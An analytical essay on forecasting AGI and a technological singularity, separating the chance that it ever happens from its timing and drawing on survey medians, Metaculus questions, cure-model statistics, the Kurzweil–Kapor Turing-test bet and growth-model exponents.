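The Forecasting Research Institute first asked its panel how likely AGI was to arrive before 2100. The median answer was 80% among experts and about the same among superforecasters. It then asked when AGI would arrive, assuming it does so before 2100. On that assumption, the median expert gave a 25% chance of arrival by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, while the median superforecaster gave a 50% chance by 2047.

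The occurrence question is whether a singularity will ever happen, and the timing question is when it will happen if it does. Forecasters often give a single number that mixes the two. "A 40% chance by 2050" could come from someone who doubts that a singularity will ever happen, or from someone who is sure it will but expects it after 2050.

### One formula for both questions

The chance that an event has happened by date t is

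chance by t = p × G(t)

Here p is the chance that the event ever happens, and G(t) is the chance that it has happened by date t if it ever does. For the institute's experts, counting only the years to 2100, p is 0.8 and G(2050) is 0.5, so the chance of AGI by 2050 is about 40%. That chance, which does not assume that AGI ever arrives, reaches 50% in about 2057. These results are rough because they combine medians of separate answers.

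Suppose one forecaster thinks the event has a 40% chance of ever happening and, if it does happen, a 90% chance of happening by 2050. Another puts these chances at 90% and 40%. Both therefore give the event a 36% chance of happening by 2050. If they also spread that 36% over the intervening years in the same way, they will get the same score whether the event happens in 2031, in 2049 or not at all by 2050. Until then, only other evidence, such as a discovery about the limits of computing, could favour one of them. If 2050 passes without the event, the first should put the chance that it ever happens at 6% and the second at 84%.

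Those figures come from Bayes' rule. If the event has not happened by date t, either it is never coming, which had probability 1 − p, or it is coming later, which had probability p(1 − G). The revised chance that it ever happens is therefore

new p = p(1 − G(t)) / (1 − p × G(t))

With p = 0.8 and G(2050) = 0.9, reaching 2050 without the event lowers p to 0.08/0.28, or about 0.29. With p = 0.8 and G(2050) = 0.5, it lowers p only to 0.67. The more confident a forecaster is about the date, the more a missed date should count against the event itself. The institute's experts spread their dates widely, so on their figures a long wait would change little:

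| Year reached without AGI | Earlier chance of AGI by that year | Revised chance of AGI before 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 20% | 75% |
| 2050 | 40% | 67% |
| 2065 | 60% | 50% |

Forecasters who miss a date usually postpone the event and go on believing in it, and the formula shows when this is reasonable. Suppose a forecaster has p = 0.8 and gives equal weight to two accounts of the timing. If the event ever happens, it has a 90% chance of happening by 2050 on the early account and a 10% chance on the late one. The forecaster begins with a 40% probability that the event will happen and the early account is right, 40% that it will happen and the late account is right, and 20% that it will never happen. If 2050 passes without the event, these become 7%, 60% and 33%. Most of the probability lost by the early account moves to the late one, which is reasonable because the forecaster allowed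 for a late date from the start. A forecaster who had accepted only the early account would have to give up most of the belief in the event.

### What waiting can reveal

A long wait can lower the probability that an event will ever happen while raising the probability that it will happen in the next interval. Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994) worked this out in *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*, using the example of a letter that has an 80% chance of being in a desk and is equally likely to be in any of the desk's eight drawers.

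| Drawers searched without success | Chance that the letter is in the desk | Chance that it is in the next drawer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 10% |
| 1 | 78% | 11% |
| 4 | 67% | 17% |
| 7 | 33% | 33% |

Suppose each of the eight drawers stands for a decade. Someone who gives a singularity an 80% chance, spread evenly over those decades, should think with each uneventful decade that it is less likely ever to happen but more likely to happen in the next decade. The rise in the last column depends on the even spread. Suppose instead that a singularity, if it is ever going to happen, has a 40% chance of arriving in each decade, however long people have already waited. The chance for the next decade then falls from 32% at the start to 28% after one uneventful decade and 14% after four.

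Falk and colleagues also describe a tourist waiting late in the evening for a bus that may have stopped running. Buses run punctually every half hour, so after half an hour the tourist knows whether the service has ended, because G reaches 1 at a known time. A fitted vertical asymptote also gives a known time. The hyperbola of 1960 put an infinite population at 13 November 2026, so a finite population after that day refutes both the date and the occurrence it forecast. Most forecasts of a singularity have no latest possible date, so waiting cannot refute them.

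Medical statisticians have a version of this problem because some treated patients will relapse and others are cured. *A Tutorial for Evaluating Cure Model Appropriateness* (Mudunkotuwa, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) gives the chance that a patient has had the event, such as a relapse, by time t as p × F₀(t), where p is the share of patients who are not cured and F₀(t) is the chance that one of them has had the event by then. This is the same formula with F₀ in place of G. To estimate p reliably, researchers must follow patients until nearly all those who will ever relapse have done so. If a study stops sooner, they cannot tell cured patients from those who have yet to relapse.

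Mudunkotuwa and colleagues illustrate this with a leukaemia trial that followed patients for about 7.3 years. The curve of event-free patients levelled off, with no events for more than a year before follow-up ended, which suggests that some patients were cured. When they cut the data off after one year, the curve was still falling. They also cite an analysis of six cancer trials in which early estimates of mean survival from cure models could differ noticeably from later ones, in an unpredictable direction.

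One method for judging whether a study's follow-up was long enough compares the share of uncured patients who have not had the event by the end of the study with the share of all patients who have not. It treats the follow-up as long enough if the first share is less than 5% of the second. For the forecaster with p = 0.8 and G(2050) = 0.9, this ratio would be 36% in 2050 and would fall below 5% only once G reached 99%. *A parametric framework for assessing and estimating sufficient follow-up time* (2026) points out that this method does not estimate how much longer a study should run.

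A singularity is harder to forecast than a leukaemia relapse, because a trial has hundreds of patients and there is only one world. The early relapses in a trial show the shape of F₀, which helps the statistician judge how many of the other patients are cured. Until a singularity happens, there are no events from which to estimate p or G, so both have to come from arguments, such as Chalmers's premises, or from measurements of the process that is supposed to cause it.

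### The case that timing is more tractable

Nobody can show that "there will be a singularity eventually" is false, because more time always remains. A forecast with a deadline, such as "there will be a singularity by the end of 2045", can be settled by that date if its author has said what would count as a singularity.

Forecasting platforms have had to account for this difference in their rules. Metaculus, an online platform that collects and scores forecasts from thousands of people, warns against questions that have a clear way to resolve as Yes but none to resolve as No. Such a question can realistically end only in Yes or in annulment, in which case nobody is scored. "Will there ever be a singularity?" is one of these questions. Someone who answered 99% would be scored only if the singularity happened, so they would face no penalty for overconfidence.

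Scores also let forecasters learn. Todd could trace his forecasting errors on mathematics tests to a misjudged trend because the results arrived within months. Nobody can learn this way from a claim that something will happen eventually. A forecaster's record on dated questions also gives other people some reason to trust or distrust the next date.

The best-known attempt to make a claim about machine intelligence testable is a bet between Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor, with $20,000 at stake for charity. According to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), Kapor's prediction in 2002 was that "By 2029 no computer — or machine intelligence — will have passed the Turing test." Turing left out such details as the length of the interviews and the skill of the judges. Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, filled them in:

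- Three judges each hold a two-hour text conversation with the computer and with each of three people, which comes to 24 hours of interviews per trial.
- The computer must convince at least two of the three judges that it is human.
- The judges also rank the four candidates from least to most human. The computer's median rank must equal or exceed that of at least two of the three people.
- A committee of three settles the remaining details. Kurzweil and Kapor each fill one seat, and together they choose the third member.
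- If a computer passes before the end of 2029, Kurzweil wins. Otherwise Kapor wins.

Under the last rule, Kapor wins whether a machine first passes in January 2030 or none ever does. In terms of the formula, the bet tests p × G at the end of 2029, but not how the two men would divide that number between p and G.

Even these rules leave room for dispute. They define a human as someone whose intelligence no machine has enhanced, inside or outside the body. A strict reading could exclude a judge who relies on a chatbot at work, though the rules allow changes if a requirement proves unfair or impossible to carry out. Without agreed rules, the question would already have caused an argument in 2014, when the press reported that a program called Eugene Goostman had passed a Turing test. Kurzweil found the program unconvincing, published a transcript of his conversation with it, and said he expected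 a long period of dubious claims.

The forecast also depends on how the test is defined. Barnett (2020), in *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, put the bet to Metaculus, where 525 forecasters at one point gave a machine an 85% chance of passing in time. On a separate question about a "long, informed, adversarial" Turing test, the median forecast was May 2029, with a 25% chance that no machine would pass before October 2033. That implies a 50% to 75% chance of a pass by the end of 2029, lower than the 85% for the bet, although a newspaper might describe both tests in the same words.

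Dated claims have the greatest advantage when the threshold is near. Kurzweil and Kapor will have waited 27 years to learn who won their bet, and a forecaster who names 2045 today will get no feedback for 19 years. A date that far off can be scored eventually, but too late to improve the forecast.

### The case that occurrence is more tractable

People can sometimes know that an event will happen without being able to predict when. An atom of carbon-14 is practically certain to decay eventually, but no theory gives the date, only a half-life of about 5,700 years. If a singularity is like this, forecasters should focus on whether the conditions for one hold and expect little from attempts to date it.

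Estimates of the date have been unstable. Roodman's estimates of the feedback exponent B for world output lay between 0.49 and 0.63 for every data set he tried, but the median explosion date ranged from 2022 to 2060. In the fits to population, a later date combined with a larger exponent fitted almost as well. Rewording a survey question shifted the dates AI researchers gave by more than a decade. Whether a singularity occurs at all, by contrast, may depend on physical limits or on how steeply research returns diminish, which theory or measurement might settle for good.

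Ord's theorem implies that capability cannot become infinite by any date if the generation time has a floor above zero, however short that floor is and however much each round improves capability. Anyone who accepts that building a new AI system always takes some minimum time can therefore put p at zero for a singularity in the sense of infinite progress. But few people expected that kind of singularity, and the theorem doesn't settle whether machines will far surpass people.

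In the power-law model, there is an asymptote if the feedback exponent B is above 0. The remaining-time formula then gives the asymptote's date from B and the present growth rate. Beliefs about B therefore imply values for both p and G.

Suppose that the efficiency of AI software now doubles every six months with AI doing all the research, and that B is equally likely to lie anywhere between −0.2 and 0.3. Three fifths of that range is above zero, so p = 0.6. An asymptote within ten years requires B to be above 0.072, which has a probability of 46%.

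| Asymptote within | B must be above | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 0.144 | 31% |
| 10 years | 0.072 | 46% |
| 20 years | 0.036 | 53% |
| 50 years | 0.014 | 57% |
| Ever | 0 | 60% |

In this model, the asymptote moves later without limit as B falls towards zero, and at zero there is no asymptote. Ten years without an explosion would rule out the larger values of B, lowering the chance of one ever happening from 60% to 27%. With the same initial beliefs about B, an economy growing at 3% a year would also have a 60% chance of an explosion, but the asymptote would be at least 111 years away. Whether an explosion occurs depends only on the sign of B, whereas its date also depends on the size of B and the present growth rate.

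That would make occurrence the easier question if researchers could measure B precisely enough, and the precision they need depends on its value. If they measure B at 0.2 with a standard error of 0.05, B is almost certainly positive, and the asymptote is roughly three to five years away at the software growth rate above. If they measure it at 0.02 with the same error, even its sign is unknown, and there could be an asymptote in ten years or none at all. Both questions are easier to answer when B is further from zero. Published estimates for AI software fall on both sides of zero.

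### What a finite record leaves open

The power law also assumes that B stays the same at every size. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that this assumption matters, because whether a curve has an asymptote depends on the growth law at every size up to infinity. Strong returns over one range can make up for weak returns over another, so measurements over a finite range cannot confirm or rule out an asymptote without a strong assumption about the rest of the curve.

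Two invented growth laws illustrate this, both starting from y = 1 with time in years.

- *Exponential and then hyperbolic.* The law is dy/dt = y until y reaches a million, and dy/dt = y²/1,000,000 after that. For 13.8 years the growth rate is perfectly constant and anyone who measures B gets exactly 0. The curve then goes to infinity within one more year.
- *Hyperbolic and then exponential.* The law is dy/dt = y² until y reaches a million, and dy/dt = 1,000,000·y after that. Researchers measure B = 1 over six orders of magnitude and predict an asymptote at the end of the first year. The quantity doubles every 22 seconds from then on but never becomes infinite.

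A sudden change at exactly a million is artificial, but a new bottleneck, or the removal of an old one, could have a similar effect. Ord still counts measured returns as evidence for or against an explosion, but he recommends also looking at how they have been changing and at how far and how quickly the generation time can fall. He warns that growth near the borderline is extremely sensitive to small differences, while measurements of intelligence are rough.

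This makes it doubtful that measurement can settle whether an asymptote will occur. The time needed to reach a finite level L, by contrast, depends only on the returns between the present size and L. The second invented law, which has no asymptote, reaches a trillion times its starting size within seven minutes of the date predicted from the hyperbola. A forecast of whether AI will become a thousand times more capable can therefore ignore what happens beyond that point, though the returns over most of the distance still lie outside the measured range.

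Choosing a finite level also changes the question of whether the event will happen. An exponential curve eventually crosses every level, so a threshold that requires only continued growth will be reached unless growth stops. The remaining uncertainty is whether growth has a ceiling below that level, or whether people or a disaster will end it first.

### Where forecasters put "never"

Forecasters who publish dates have to account for the possibility that the event will never happen. On Metaculus, the writer of a date question can leave the upper end of the range open. If the event has not happened by the last date, the question resolves as later than that date. For example, a question about when SpaceX's Super Heavy booster would first fly resolved as "after 29 March 2022", the upper bound. Such a question resolves the same way whether the event happens one day after the bound or never.

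How much probability forecasters place beyond a question's upper bound depends largely on where that bound is. Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) has a bound in December 2199, and an early snapshot shows 1.7% beyond it. Metaculus' *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be* (2021) concerns the wait for superintelligence and has a bound of 600 months. Forecasters placed 12.1% beyond it, with a median wait of about 30 months. The 12.1% covers both people who expect superintelligence to take more than fifty years and people who think it will never come.

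A median from such a question includes the possibility of "never", whereas the Forecasting Research Institute's median of 2050 excludes it. Leaving out the 12.1% for "never" would shorten the median wait for superintelligence from 30 months to roughly 22. Including the 20% chance that the institute's experts gave to no AGI before 2100 would move its median from 2050 to about 2057. The institute's 2050 and the November 2030 that Metaculus listed in 2026 for general AI are therefore different kinds of median, and they also rest on different definitions and come from different forecasters.

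The institute's question also depends on a vote, so the 80% is strictly the chance that more than half of its panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. A vote count is easy to check, and the definition gives the panel numerical criteria, such as a cost of at most five times that of equivalent human labour. But a panel can recognise AGI too early or too late, and the researchers in the Cybernews survey disagreed about whether something like it already existed.

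An earlier question on the same panel had a worse problem, according to *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (2025). The question asked respondents to predict what percentage of panelists would choose each of several scenarios in December 2030. The critic could not see how to derive a probability from such an answer. If someone gives a scenario a 51% chance and expects the panelists to agree about what has happened, they expect that scenario to get either almost all of the votes or almost none. The question about AGI avoids this difficulty by asking for a probability directly.

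The institute also asked how AI's impact by 2040 would rank on the Technological Richter Scale, the writer Nate Silver's scale for grading technologies by their effect on society. The top level, 10, is for changes comparable to the rise of humans. Experts gave level 10 an average probability of 11%, and superforecasters gave it 8.5%. Of these forecasts, this one is the closest to a dated probability of a singularity, meaning a transformation of human life. It gives one value of p × G but does not show whether those who answered "no" meant later or never.

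### A chain of dated thresholds

Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* recommend replacing a question that is too vague to check with several specific ones. They use the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock's test of whether a clairvoyant could look into the future and say definitively if the event had happened. "Will the US decline as a world power?" fails this test, while questions about the country's rank in the International Monetary Fund's list of economies, the dollar's place among reserve currencies and the size of the public debt pass. A forecaster could likewise ask for the dates of a series of measurable steps towards the singularity.

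The AI Futures Project already works like this. Lifland and colleagues forecast an "Automated Coder", an AI system so good at coding that the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding, followed by more capable systems up to and beyond the superhuman AI researcher. They use METR's time horizon to estimate how much computing the Automated Coder will need. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* similarly treats scores on hard coding tests as a sign of how far AI might improve its own development. Its median expert expected AI to score 14% on one of these tests in 2026, but AI had passed that score by the end of 2025.

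Each step raises the questions of whether and when it will happen. The chance that all the steps happen is the product of the chances of each step, estimated on the assumption that the earlier ones have happened. Suppose these chances are 95% for automated coding, 90% for automated AI research after that, and 60% for an intelligence explosion after that. The chance of the explosion is then 51%, and it rises only to 60% if the first two steps happen. By then, forecasters would have scores on two questions but would have learned little about the third, the one believers and sceptics disagree about.

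Dates are harder to combine than probabilities. Metaculus's 2026 medians were September 2027 for the first weakly general AI system and 28 months for the wait from there to superintelligence. Adding them puts superintelligence in January 2030, ten months before the median date for the first fully general system, which should arrive no later than superintelligence. Different people answered the questions, but even one person's medians can't always be added. If each of two independent waits has a 60% chance of lasting one year and a 40% chance of lasting ten, the median of each is one year, but the median of their total is eleven.

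A chain also favours steps that are easy to measure. Ord points out that a system with an infinite time horizon on METR's tasks might still be unable to keep learning, learn from few examples or be creative. If an explosion depends on those abilities, a forecaster could predict every measured step correctly and still be wrong about the singularity. The chain also commits the forecaster to one route. Vinge thought superhuman intelligence might come from biological improvement of the human mind, which would bypass the steps in the chain.

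The steps may also come too close together to be useful. If feedback shortens each successive wait, the last thresholds before an explosion could fall within weeks of one another, and forecasters would hardly learn the result for one before the next had passed. Nearly all they learned would then come from the early steps, when growth was still at its ordinary pace.

Adding a last step that measures the transformation itself can repair some of the loss. Metaculus has a question about the world's average economic growth five years after AGI. Its 35 forecasters gave a median of 7.4% a year, with the middle half of their probability between 3.4% and 11.6%. That would be about three times the present pace but far below the 20% that Nordhaus chose as his threshold for an economic singularity. On these figures, an economic singularity is unlikely in the first five years after AGI. The forecast can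 be scored only if AGI arrives, and only five years after it does.
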